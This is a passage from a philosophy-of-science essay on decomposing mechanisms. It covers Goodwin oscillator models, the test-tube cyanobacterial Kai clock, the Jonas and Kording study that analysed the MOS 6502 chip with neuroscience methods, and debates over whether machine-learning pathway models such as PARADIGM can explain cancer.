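Goodwin wrongly concluded from simulations on an analogue computer that an exponent of 2 or 3 would be enough to sustain oscillations. He may have mistaken slowly fading ones for lasting ones. J. S. Griffith corrected him in 1968. (Bechtel and Abrahamsen give Griffith's limit as 9, but the derivation gives 8.)

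A system can leave an unstable resting state without settling into a regular rhythm. *Instability of equilibrium and convergence to periodic orbits in strongly 2-cooperative systems* (2025) proves that loops of this kind with at least three steps settle into a repeating cycle from a wide range of starting points. In the three-step case, the proof covers every starting point except those where X and Z are both above their resting levels and Y is below its resting level, or where X and Z are both below and Y is above.

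### Making the loop plausible

An exponent above 8 is implausible in a cell. Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé (2013), in *The Goodwin Model*, note that repressors binding to one another or to a gene rarely produce exponents above 3 or 4. So either the cell's feedback is different or the three equations leave something out, and modellers have found several possible omissions.

One is a limit on how fast proteins decay, because the enzymes that break them down in a cell can work only so fast. *Are circadian amplitudes and periods correlated?* describes a version of the model with this limit, which oscillates with a lower exponent. Albert Goldbeter's 1995 model of the fly clock also includes enzymes that can become saturated, and two steps in which PER takes up phosphate before it enters the nucleus. It keeps oscillating with an exponent of 4. Goldbeter had no measured values for most of his constants,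 so he chose ones that biologists considered plausible.

Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé looked for a mechanism that could produce the steep response. In their model, the repressor is an enzyme that adds phosphates to a second protein, which stops activating the gene only when all of its phosphate sites are full. With ten sites, the response is about as abrupt as the Goodwin model needs. But the phosphate reactions have to be fast. Slowing them a hundredfold lengthened the period from about 40 time units to 54, and slowing them ten-thousandfold stopped the oscillation.

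The Goodwin model also treats the cell as a well-stirred liquid. Rojas, Piro and Garcia (2023), in *Biological rhythms generated by a single activator-repressor loop with heterogeneity and diffusion*, instead put the gene in one place and the machinery that makes protein in another, and let the molecules diffuse between them. A two-step loop, which can never oscillate when well stirred, then oscillated with an exponent of 3, but only at intermediate distances. A loop with three molecules and realistic constants needed an exponent of at least 5 to oscillate at distances that would fit inside a cell. They added no molecule or reaction to the loop, so the difference came entirely from the locations of its parts.

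Bechtel thinks that such models are essential to recomposing a mechanism. *Explanation without tracking mechanism operation* quotes him as saying that the purpose of a simulation is "to determine whether the proposed mechanism would exhibit the phenomenon". Experiments had shown that levels of PER and its mRNA cycle and that PER affects its own gene. Goldbeter's model showed that a loop of such parts could keep time, which the experiments had not shown.

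This is weaker than showing that the fly's clock works that way. Saturated enzymes, multiple phosphates and slow diffusion can each make the loop oscillate, so a successful simulation cannot show which of them the cell relies on. Matching more of the data does not always help to choose between models either. *A curvature-based criterion for harmonic circadian waveforms* (2026) examines the shape of circadian rhythms by plotting the level of a molecule against its rate of change. A perfect sine wave gives an ellipse, and the paper counts a rhythm as harmonic if its curve always bends in the same direction. The Goodwin model with equal decay rates passed this test for every combination of constants that made it oscillate. Experimental data mostly seem to pass as well, but so do circadian models in general, so the test gives little reason to prefer one of them.

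### A clock in a test tube

By the end of the 1990s researchers had found feedback on genes in the clocks of flies, mammals and fungi, and most expected to find it at the centre of every clock. The clock of cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria, seemed to fit this pattern. It depends on three genes, kaiA, kaiB and kaiC, and in 1998 Takao Kondo and his colleagues proposed that the protein KaiC represses its own gene.

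In 2005 the same laboratory found that the loop could not be keeping the time. In the dark, these bacteria almost stop copying genes and making proteins, yet the amount of phosphate attached to KaiC kept rising and falling every day. Masato Nakajima and colleagues then mixed purified KaiA, KaiB and KaiC with ATP in a test tube. The mixture had no genes and could not make new protein, but the phosphate on KaiC still cycled with a period of about a day, which hardly changed with temperature. When the researchers used mutant KaiC from bacteria with fast or slow clocks, the cycle in the test tube was also fast or slow.

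Biochemists have since worked out roughly how the cycle runs. KaiA makes KaiC attach phosphate to itself. Once KaiC has enough phosphate, it binds KaiB, and the two together capture KaiA. Without free KaiA, KaiC loses its phosphate and releases the other proteins, and the cycle can begin again.

This recomposition is unusually direct because Nakajima and colleagues put the parts together and got a rhythm, whereas Goldbeter had to show with equations that his parts would produce one. The result also shows that a schema can be right at one level of abstraction and wrong at another. The cyanobacterial clock still works by delayed negative feedback, but the feedback acts between finished proteins instead of on a gene. In 2011 John O'Neill and Akhilesh Reddy found a daily chemical cycle in human red blood cells, which have no nucleus and so cannot transcribe genes.

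Living cyanobacteria also have gene feedback, and the test-tube experiments don't show what that feedback contributes. In 2025 Li, LiWang and Subramaniam sealed the Kai proteins inside artificial membranes about the size of cells. Many of these containers kept a daily rhythm for several days, though fewer did when they were small or held little protein. The researchers' calculations suggest that gene feedback matters mainly for keeping clocks synchronised across a population.

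### Can an explanation do without parts?

Some philosophers take models like Goodwin's to show that biologists have moved beyond decomposition and localisation. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, were answering a claim by David Kaplan, Carl Craver and Bechtel that every explanation of a biological system, including a dynamical one, must ultimately rest on a mechanism. With the reasoning about networks filled in from Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, who rejects it, the argument is:

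1. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts and operations, and assigns the operations to the parts.
2. In some complex systems, the behaviour of the whole depends on the pattern of connections across the entire network, so nobody can locate it in particular parts.
3. In such systems, what each component does also depends on its place in the network, so nobody can specify it by studying the component alone.
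4. Scientists nevertheless explain how these systems behave, especially in the study of large networks in the brain.
5. Therefore, either philosophers must stretch the idea of mechanistic explanation to include cases without decomposition or localisation, or some biological explanations are not mechanistic.

In the Goodwin loop, oscillation is a property of the whole network. It depends jointly on the exponent, the degree of repression and the number of steps, and no single molecule oscillates by itself. Decomposition can still succeed here because, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out, the variables and terms of such a model correspond to parts and operations. X is an amount of mRNA, and k₂X is the rate at which the cell makes protein from it. The number 8 comes from counting the steps. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this dynamic mechanistic explanation, and say that the equations recompose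 what experiments have taken apart.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen used to give equations less credit, writing in 2006 that equations do not specify the parts of a mechanism or how they are organised. Zednik, in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, thinks this was a mistake, because equations can describe the same properties as a diagram. Zednik seems right about the Goodwin model, as long as someone also says what X, Y and Z stand for. Without that, the three equations could describe many things, and for 25 years nobody could connect them with a real clock.

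A component's behaviour can depend on its surroundings. Mammals have a central clock in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region of the brain. When researchers separated its nerve cells in a dish, the cells' periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, although in the animal they keep a common time. Bechtel agrees that studies of isolated cells gave only a first approximation. But modellers can add signals between cells to a model of the single cell and calculate whether the cells will synchronise. As with the enzyme whose supply other enzymes have changed, knowledge of the component alone still helps to predict what it does when it interacts with others. Silberstein and Chemero need cases in which such knowledge would not help.

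Zednik has a different objection. He argues that decomposition and localisation are ways of looking for a mechanism, and that researchers can abandon them and still look for one. His main example is how the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds the source of a chemical by sweeping its head from side to side. Anatomists had already mapped its 302 nerve cells and their roughly 7,000 connections, but the map did not show which cells mattered for this behaviour or what they did.

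Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery built a simulated worm with a very simple nervous system and let a computer select the circuits that most reliably found the source of a chemical. The 77 successful circuits differed in their wiring, but all of them turned the worm towards the source when the chemical grew stronger and away when it grew weaker. The rest of the mechanism lay outside the nervous system, since each sweep of the head changed the concentration that the worm sensed. Izquierdo and Randall Beer then took the map of the real worm's nervous system and removed the cells with weak or indirect connections. The few intermediate cells that remained included some that experimenters had already identified by destroying cells in living worms.

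Zednik admits that the agreement among the 77 circuits could come from the simplifications in the simulation. The case still shows that researchers can find candidate operations without first dividing the behaviour into steps. It is a weaker example of doing without decomposition, because the pruning began with a worm that anatomists had already divided into cells. The resulting explanation also assigns operations to parts, even if one of those parts is the worm's environment.

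*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a follow-up to the original argument, responds to broader accounts of mechanism with a dilemma. If mechanists define their explanations by decomposition and localisation, their philosophy is false of many complex systems. If they drop that definition, mechanistic explanations hardly differ from other causal or dynamical ones, and the philosophy becomes trivial.

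The charge of triviality goes too far. A sine curve fitted to the times at which flies emerge would reproduce their rhythm and could even predict emergence times for the following week. But it has no term for PER, so nobody could use it to work out what a change in PER would do. The Goodwin model has such terms, and a mechanist can point to this difference without requiring every part to be separable from the rest.

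Deciding which parts to include is harder. By Craver's test, as Zednik reports it, something is a component if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the whole changes it. In 2009 Zhang and colleagues reduced the activity of genes across the human genome one at a time. Bechtel reports that, besides the recognised clock genes, they found more than 200 that affect the strength or period of the rhythm and whose own activity follows that rhythm. On Craver's test, all of these genes look like parts of the clock, including many that biologists usually assign to other mechanisms such as metabolism. Bechtel accepts that researchers partly decide where the clock ends, and that a model with a narrow boundary is a first approximation.

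## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Engineers designed the microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, and have a plan of it. Researchers can therefore test a method of discovery by applying it to the chip as if nobody knew how it worked, and then comparing the findings with what engineers know. Biologists can't check their answer this way when they work out where a cell's clock ends, because nobody designed the clock.

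The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this test with standard methods for analysing brain data. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A project called Visual6502 had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors and all their connections. With this map, a simulator can calculate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Neuroscientists have nothing nearly as complete for a human brain.

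Jonas and Kording used three video games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing, which produced more than 250 frames.

### Removing one transistor at a time

In their version of a brain lesion study, Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" state. They then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

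| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so there is a slip of one somewhere.)

None of the 186 transistors that only one game needs can have been designed for that game, because all three games are newer than the chip. Donkey Kong, for example, came out in 1981. A neuroscientist who got these results from a brain would probably be most interested in these transistors, and might conclude that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions that any program can use.

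### How an engineer divides the chip

A transistor in the 6502 is a switch. Engineers combine a few transistors into a logic gate, where a fixed rule determines the output from the inputs. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. They combine gates into adders, which add numbers, and into registers, which each store eight binary digits. The chip works in a repeating cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts the instruction needs, and those parts carry it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers. A game is a long series of such instructions.

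The one-bit adder shows how an analyst could find the middle levels of this hierarchy. Binary addition goes column by column, like addition on paper. In each column, we add two digits and the carry from the column to the right, then write down one digit of the result and carry the other.

| Number of 1s among the three inputs | Digit written down | Digit carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
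| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Call the two digits A and B and the incoming carry C. An XOR gate gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Five gates are then enough for a column:

X = A XOR B

digit written down = X XOR C

digit carried = (A AND B) OR (X AND C)

To add eight-digit numbers, an engineer can link eight of these circuits in a row, so that each one's carry goes into the next.

Suppose an analyst has only a list of the gates and wires. The wire for X leads to two gates in its own column, and the wire for the carry leads to two gates in the next column, so counting connections gives no reason to draw a boundary at the carry instead of at X. A piece made of half of one column and half of the next would repeat along the row just as regularly. But it would not perform a step of addition, so it would be no more a working part than one of Craver's cubes of cell. An analyst who knows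 what binary addition requires can look for a group of gates with three inputs and two outputs that follows the table, and will put the boundary at the carry.

This knowledge also greatly reduces the number of tests needed. The whole adder has seventeen inputs, counting a carry into the first column, and these have 131,072 possible combinations. An analyst who suspects that it is a row of eight one-bit adders can test each with eight combinations, or 64 in all, if each column's inputs can be set separately. Engineers can build an adder in several ways, so the analyst should look for circuits that match the table rather than a particular arrangement of gates. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip has them.

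The adder also shows how a transistor can be necessary for only one game. Suppose damage fixes the carry out of the rightmost column at 1. Two odd numbers still add up correctly, because that column should produce a carry anyway. Any other sum comes out 2 too high, so 2 + 3 gives 7. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds an even number during startup, the damage will stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running. But the transistor helped to carry a digit in all three games, so calling it a Donkey Kong transistor repeats the mistake of Gregory's careless investigator, who thought a resistor was a hum-suppressor.

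### Signals that resemble a brain's

The other analyses produced data that looked surprisingly like recordings from a brain. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse, and plotted how often this happened against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five the paper shows is directly involved in setting it. They probably switched at different rates in different stages of the game, and the picture also changed from stage to stage.

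When the researchers compared 64 transistors, most pairs were nearly uncorrelated. Yet a model that treated all of them as independent badly mispredicted how often many switched at once. Real neurons show the same combination, which neuroscientists often take as a clue to how neurons interact. The researchers also averaged the activity in several regions of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many cells. Each region had its own rhythms, which were by-products of the chip's computation, and the spread of power across frequencies resembled a brain's.

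Two methods did find some real features. Granger causality tests whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past together than from its own past alone. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which is the register that collects results, and that the decoder affects the status bits. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two independent parts of the decoder. The other method, a form of dimension reduction, looked for six signals that could be mixed in different proportions to reproduce the activity of all 3,510 transistors. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

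Even these modest successes relied on already knowing how the chip worked. The researchers had placed the regions for the Granger analysis on circuits they could already name. Without the chip's plan, they would have inferred only that one unidentified patch of silicon influenced another. They recognised the clock by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they knew, and they had chosen six because that number gave the most interpretable result.

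The analysis of the wiring has the same limitation. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2014) introduced a method that sorts cells into types by assuming that cells of the same type have similar chances of connecting to others at a given distance. For 950 mouse retinal cells, the types roughly matched anatomists' broad classes, though not all 71 of their finer ones. In the part of the 6502 that holds three of its registers, the method separated transistors that store a digit from those that mostly invert a signal and those that connect the registers to a shared data line.

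In 2014, Jonas and Kording described this as automatically discovering the structure of a microprocessor, but in 2017 they called it "superficially impressive" and nowhere near an understanding of how the chip works. The later verdict seems fairer. The method found real groups of transistors from wiring and position alone, but the descriptions of those groups came from the original schematics. Transistors of the same type also don't necessarily work together as a unit. We can know that a transistor belongs to an inverter without knowing which larger circuit needs the inverted signal.

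### Lazebnik's radio

An essay by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), inspired the study. Lazebnik imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it is a box that should play music. They obtain a large supply of working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. Someone finds that the music stops without a certain wire. The wire leads to a long metal object, which the finder names the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that other radios need a graphite object instead, and the two sides argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object matters.

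This approach will sometimes repair a radio, for example if one component is visibly burnt. It will probably fail if several adjustable components are set wrongly, because neither their appearance nor their connections will have changed. Similarly, the diagram of the Goodwin loop is the same whether or not the loop can keep oscillating.

Lazebnik thinks an engineer could fix the radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so an engineer can calculate what the circuit will do. An engineer can also recognise a module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. Biologists can't do either with their own diagrams, which put a favourite protein in the middle and draw arrows from it to everything else.

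The contrast is real, but the notation probably deserves less of the credit than the knowledge behind it. A symbol for a resistor is useful because engineers already know how resistors behave. Biologists could adopt equally strict symbols for proteins and gain little until someone had measured what the proteins do. Lazebnik has a partial answer, which is that a formal description would at least make clear what to measure. (His own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.)

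### Is the comparison fair?

Critics have objected to almost every part of the analogy, including the use of games. A game uses much of the chip at once as it starts up, so damage to almost any part can stop it. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they chose not to do this because neuroscientists can hardly ever get an animal to use only one function of its brain. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a model of neuroscience, but it also means that the lesion results reflect both the method and a poor task. A researcher would also have to suspect that the chip adds before trying to isolate addition.

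In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) draw a related lesson from the study. They distinguish the processes that govern behaviour from the processor that carries them out, and doubt that studying the processor is the best way to infer the processes. They are clearly right about the 6502, since much of the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall is in the program, not the chip.

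Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that brains are highly redundant, with circuits that can take over when others fail. This difference is real, but it makes lesion studies harder to interpret, because removing a part that is normally important may have no visible effect if another circuit takes over.

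Sejnowski's other points are more of a problem for the study. Evolution has made human brains highly specialised, for instance in recognising an angry face at a glance, and learning changes the connections between nerve cells. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine whose wiring stays the same whatever program it runs. A brain could therefore contain parts that serve one behaviour, even though the chip has none. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than their processor. So the absence of a Donkey Kong transistor is not evidence that brains lack a region for recognising faces. But it does show that the lesion experiment would have given much the same kind of result whether or not such a part existed.

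A designed system should be easier to take apart in one respect, because there is reason to expect modules in it. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij note in *Modern Alchemy* that people who reverse-engineer computers rely on known principles of design and expect separate modules, because the builders had to make and test them. They describe how the Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's System/360 computers between 1967 and 1971. The copies could run IBM's software, but some had very different internal parts, so even a complete match in behaviour did not determine what was inside. Guest and colleagues conclude that reverse engineering cannot make sense of anything that nobody engineered. If that covers decomposition in general, it goes too far, because biochemists decomposed fermentation successfully. But they are right that a neuroscientist needs some reason other than design to expect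 modules.

Another objection to the chip study is that neuroscientists combine these methods and use psychological theory to decide what to test, as Wernicke did when he interpreted brain damage through an account of what speech requires. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined a combined effort. One researcher measures voltages on a computer's circuit board, another maps the heat it gives off, a third probes single circuits, and a fourth compares a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. They find that the video card is necessary for the display and that the processor is a "hub", but they still cannot say how the computer works. Brown invented this outcome, but the story makes it plausible that adding more methods of the same sort would not have made the chip study succeed.

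A different sort of method might have worked. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes experiments on larval zebrafish in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of nerve cells that were active during swimming. The effects were graded and sometimes surprising. Destroying one area that seemed important for swimming made the fish swim more often. The researchers also stimulated small groups of cells and watched which others responded, which Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip. Benster argues that an analyst could set the voltages on a few transistors, read the result, and use this method to work out the gates, then an adder, and eventually the whole hierarchy.

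This would work if the analyst stimulated the right transistors together. There are about 3 × 10⁵² ways to choose twenty transistors out of 3,510. The wiring rules out nearly all of them, but as the adder shows, it does not always mark the boundary of a unit. Benster admits that nobody knows what a brain's modules are, or whether it has this kind of hierarchy.

The complaint about theory is therefore correct, and Jonas and Kording hardly dispute it. They describe their study as a check on the naive use of these methods, and list better theories among the things that would have helped. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) states more bluntly that the study lacked a "prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles".

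### Other systems with known workings

One weakness of the chip study is that Jonas and Kording had no measure of understanding and judged for themselves that their results fell short. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard. A good description of a circuit must be short and must be enough to work out a minimal intervention that would make the circuit compute something else. A description of the adder meets this standard easily. To make the adder subtract B from A, one inverts every digit of B and sets the first carry to 1. A list of the transistors that each game needs would not help anyone find that change.

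Engineers who recover the design of an unfamiliar chip have had much more success than the neuroscience methods, because they start with assumptions about how people design chips. Jonas and Kording left such assumptions out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of work on recovering chip designs, describes how engineers divide a "sea of gates" into registers, arithmetic circuits and control logic. They commonly assume that the digits of a single number pass through similar circuits, so they group storage elements with similar incoming logic into a register and suspect that those that do not fit belong to the control logic.

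Some recent work relies on less explicit assumptions. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) presents LOCA, a system in which language-model agents reconstruct operations such as arithmetic and shifts from gates with no meaningful names. The agents get no templates for the operations they should find. But other researchers already use language models to write chip designs from a specification, so the models have presumably learned much of what engineers know. LOCA also starts from gates, so someone has already done the first step of grouping transistors.

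For brains, the nearest equivalent is a simulated animal. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a virtual zebrafish that responds to moving images, and researchers can inspect all of its connections. They ran a computer search for a model that would reproduce the activity of its nerve cells. When they supplied a list of which connections exist, the search found a model whose connections had the correct signs (excitatory or inhibitory) and close to the correct strengths. This is a much better result than anything from the 6502, and the researchers could check it against the simulation's actual connections. But they had already divided the fish's nervous system into cells and specified where the connections were, so the search only had to find what each connection does.

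## Cancer pathways: does machine learning trade explanation for prediction?

Biologists have collected thousands of cases in which one molecule in a human cell raises or lowers the activity of another. They usually cannot see how active each molecule is in a particular patient's tumour. PARADIGM, a program that Charles Vaske and colleagues published in 2010, estimates these activities. Like the search for a model of the zebrafish, it starts from a list of connections, but it has to infer the state of each part.

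The philosophers Ratti and López-Rubio (2018) use PARADIGM as their main example in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*. They argue that such programs predict better as their models gain components, but that people can turn only fairly small models into explanations. If so, molecular biologists who use machine learning to improve their predictions end up with worse explanations.

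### How PARADIGM works

Two patients with the same type of cancer may share few mutations. But their mutated genes often belong to the same pathway, a group of molecules that interact to carry out a process such as cell division. PARADIGM therefore looks for disrupted pathways. It represents each pathway as a network whose nodes stand for genes, proteins and complexes (several molecules bound together). A node can be activated (+1), normal (0) or deactivated (−1). Most links are labelled only as positive or negative, and the model does not represent how one molecule influences another.

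To find the state it should expect for a node, the program lets the linked nodes vote. Each casts its own state, multiplied by −1 if the link is negative. Take p53, a protein that can stop damaged cells from dividing. An enzyme called ATM activates it, and a protein called MDM2 inhibits it. In an invented patient, the votes on whether p53 is active might be:

| Input | State | Link | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
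| Amount of p53 protein | +1 | Positive | +1 |
| ATM | 0 | Positive | 0 |
| MDM2 | +1 | Negative | −1 |

A zero doesn't count as a vote, so this is a tie. Vaske and colleagues resolve ties as −1 to give more weight to inhibitors and lost genes, so the expected state of p53 is −1, or deactivated. If ATM were activated too, the vote would be two to one and the expected state would be +1. When a node needs all of its inputs, as a complex does, the lowest of their states counts as a single vote. The program gives the expected state a probability of 99.9% and splits the rest between the other two states.

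Laboratories can measure how many copies of a gene a tumour has and how much mRNA it makes, but most of the other states are hidden. The program infers them from measurements elsewhere in the pathway. Suppose that MDM2 is the only input to p53 and inhibits it, and that p53 is the only input to the gene p21 and activates it. Before any measurement, the three states of MDM2 are equally likely. The laboratory then finds a lot of p21 mRNA. The probability of this result is 0.7 if p21 is activated, 0.2 if it is normal and 0.1 if it is deactivated. If we ignore the small uncertainty in each link, Bayes' rule gives a 70% chance that MDM2 is deactivated, 20% that it is normal and 10% that it is activated.

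Vaske and colleagues ran PARADIGM on data from breast tumours and from glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. It found roughly 500 altered entities per breast cancer patient and 600 per glioblastoma patient. To test its ranking of the most disrupted pathways, they made decoys by replacing the genes in each real pathway with other genes. PARADIGM ranked a real pathway above a decoy 67% of the time for breast cancer and 64% for glioblastoma, compared with 60% for both using an older method called SPIA. These scores are modest, since guessing would give 50%, though no method could score 100% if some real pathways are undisturbed in these cancers. The inferred activities also divided the glioblastoma patients into four groups, one of which survived significantly longer.

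### The argument from memory

Ratti and López-Rubio's argument has five steps:

1. A mechanistic model begins as a guess about how a phenomenon might come about. Biologists can turn the guess into an explanation only if the model is intelligible to them.
2. A model is intelligible if biologists can use it to plan experiments. For that, they must be able to anticipate how changing one part would affect the others.
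3. People work out such effects one part at a time and lose track of earlier results as they go on. Models with very many parts are therefore not intelligible.
4. Programs like PARADIGM perform better with more parts.
5. So the better such a program performs, the less chance biologists have of turning its models into explanations.

Craver and Darden illustrate the second step with a defence that some bacteria have against viruses. One enzyme cuts DNA at certain sequences, which destroys the invader. A second enzyme attaches methyl groups to the same sequences in the bacterium's own DNA, which protects them. Anyone who knows this can predict that if the second enzyme is missing, the first will cut up the bacterium's DNA. An experimenter can block the second enzyme to test this. They call this a build-it test, because the model works like a recipe for producing or altering the phenomenon.

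The third step relies on Mary Hegarty's finding that people follow the pulleys in a diagram one by one. In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty explains this by the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. As people add components, everything in working memory fades until too little is left to work out the next motion. In *Mental animation in the visuospatial sketchpad*, Sims and Hegarty (1997) asked people to solve such problems while remembering either a pattern of dots in a grid or a list of letters. The problems interfered more with memory for the dots than with memory for the letters, so people seem to rely on spatial memory in particular. In *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, Hegarty and Sims (1994) found that people with low spatial ability make more errors on these tasks.

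This is good evidence of a limit for someone looking at a diagram of pulleys, but weaker evidence of one for a biologist who has months, colleagues and a computer. Ratti and López-Rubio don't specify the exact limit, but they think no one can recompose a mechanism from hundreds of molecules.

### The argument from prediction error

In a longer paper, López-Rubio and Ratti, in *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, reach the same conclusion from the statistics of prediction. Suppose that a quantity y depends on x through a true relation f, plus random noise with variance σ². A learning program estimates f from a sample of data, and we can call its estimate g. A different sample would give a slightly different g. Averaged over samples, the squared error of a prediction is

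E[(y − g(x))²] = σ² + (E[g(x)] − f(x))² + E[(g(x) − E[g(x)])²]

The first term is noise, which no model can remove. The second is the square of the bias, which is how far the average estimate is from the truth. The third is the variance, or how much the estimates change from one sample to the next. Simple models tend to have high bias and complex ones high variance.

López-Rubio and Ratti give the example of predicting tomorrow's temperature everywhere on Earth from today's readings. One could use the average of all weather stations, or divide the surface into patches and use the average for each. For a numerical example, suppose a place is 10 degrees warmer than the world average, 2 degrees warmer than its large patch's average, and half a degree warmer than its small patch's average. Suppose also that there are 5,100 evenly spread stations, each with a random error whose variance is 16.

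| Model | Bias squared | Variance | Sum | Sum with ten times as many stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world average | 100 | 0.003 | 100 | 100 |
| 510 large patches | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 5,100 small patches | 0.25 | 16 | 16.3 | 1.9 |

With the original stations, the middle model is best, because each small patch has only one station. With ten times as many stations, the most detailed model is best. A learning program with plenty of data can therefore use complex models without high variance. López-Rubio and Ratti add that the techniques for handling many samples also handle many input variables, so researchers add variables to improve prediction further, and the models become too complex for people to understand. Small mechanistic models remain intelligible but predict worse, because they oversimplify and so have high bias. López-Rubio and Ratti conclude that biologists who want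 the best performance from machine learning "cannot even in principle elaborate fully-fledged mechanistic explanation".

The statistics are sound, but they do not support such a strong conclusion. In the table, the largest model predicts worse than the other patch model until it has enough data, so adding parts does not always improve prediction. The largest model is also easy to understand. Each of its 5,100 averages affects only its own patch, so anyone can say what would happen if one of them changed. A large model is hard to follow when its parts interact, as they do in a system that is not nearly decomposable. López-Rubio and Ratti themselves say that even a small model can be unintelligible if its variables are related in a complicated way, which would make the number of parts a poor measure of intelligibility.

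### Forty-three cancer studies

López-Rubio and Ratti also looked for the trade-off in practice, by reading 43 publications from The Cancer Genome Atlas and sorting them by aim. The Atlas was a large American project that ran from 2005 to 2016, sequenced thousands of tumours and relied heavily on machine learning. The first three rows of the table cover the project's 31 main publications, and the other rows cover 12 that compared types of cancer.

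| Aim | Publications |
|---|---|
| Measure which mutations go with a type of cancer | 6 |
| Also place the mutated genes in known pathways | 10 |
| Also sketch mechanisms for a few of the genes | 15 |
| Find patterns of mutation across types of cancer | 4 |
| Find abstract mechanisms that several types may share | 6 |
| Develop algorithms | 2 |

None of the 43 fully explained how a type of cancer comes about. Many had other uses for their models, such as sorting tumours into groups with similar mutations so that doctors can classify a new patient's tumour. Such a classification can help with diagnosis even if nobody knows the mechanism.

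This fits the argument, but it is what we would expect anyway, because the project set out to catalogue the genetic changes in tumours. López-Rubio and Ratti do not compare it with cancer research that did not use machine learning. Their standard is also very high for a single publication. Biochemists took about forty years to get from Buchner's zymase to the full pathway of fermentation, and no single paper in that time would have met that standard.

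The 15 publications that sketched mechanisms seem to count against the trade-off. Researchers used computers to narrow a very long list of mutations to a few genes, and several groups then tested such genes in experiments. This is an early stage of localisation. López-Rubio and Ratti reply that narrowing the list this way ignores most of the complexity that machine learning had captured. That is true, but every mechanistic model leaves out most of the cell. The philosopher Fridolin Gross argues more generally that molecular biologists often combine machine learning with older methods to build explanations.

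### Who chose the parts?

PARADIGM is an odd example of a learned model, because biologists had already supplied its parts and links. Vaske and colleagues took them from a database of the US National Cancer Institute, whose curators had collected interactions from published experiments. Ratti and López-Rubio report that the program "makes no attempt to infer new interactions", but in a note to their later paper they contradict this, saying that it learns the structure of the interactions. PARADIGM learns from the data how measurements relate to hidden states, and then estimates those states in each patient.

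The decomposition and the size of the network therefore both came from domain theory. If a pathway has too many entities for a biologist to take in, that is because biologists have discovered hundreds of them. This knowledge also mattered to the result. PARADIGM did somewhat better with the real pathways than with decoys that had the same wiring and differed only in which gene sat where. Ratti has since argued, with Termine and Facchini in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2024), that building a machine learning model is mostly indifferent to domain theory. If that is right, PARADIGM would have to be an exception.

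Researchers can also use such a network to study one gene at a time. *PARADIGM-SHIFT predicts the function of mutations in multiple cancers* (2012) describes a method that estimates a gene's activity twice, once from the molecules that regulate it and once from the molecules it regulates. If the first estimate for a mutated gene is normal but the second is high, the mutation has probably made the gene's product overactive. The computer uses many parts of the network to reach this conclusion, but the reasoning is easy to explain, and an experimenter could test the conclusion by blocking the gene.

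Grouping the parts also helps. *MPAC* (2025), a newer method for inferring pathway activity in tumours, relies on changes to different genes in one pathway having similar effects on the whole pathway, as they sometimes can. When they do, a biologist can follow a few dozen pathways instead of thousands of genes, much as one thermometer per pair of compartments was enough in Simon's building.

### A large model built by hand

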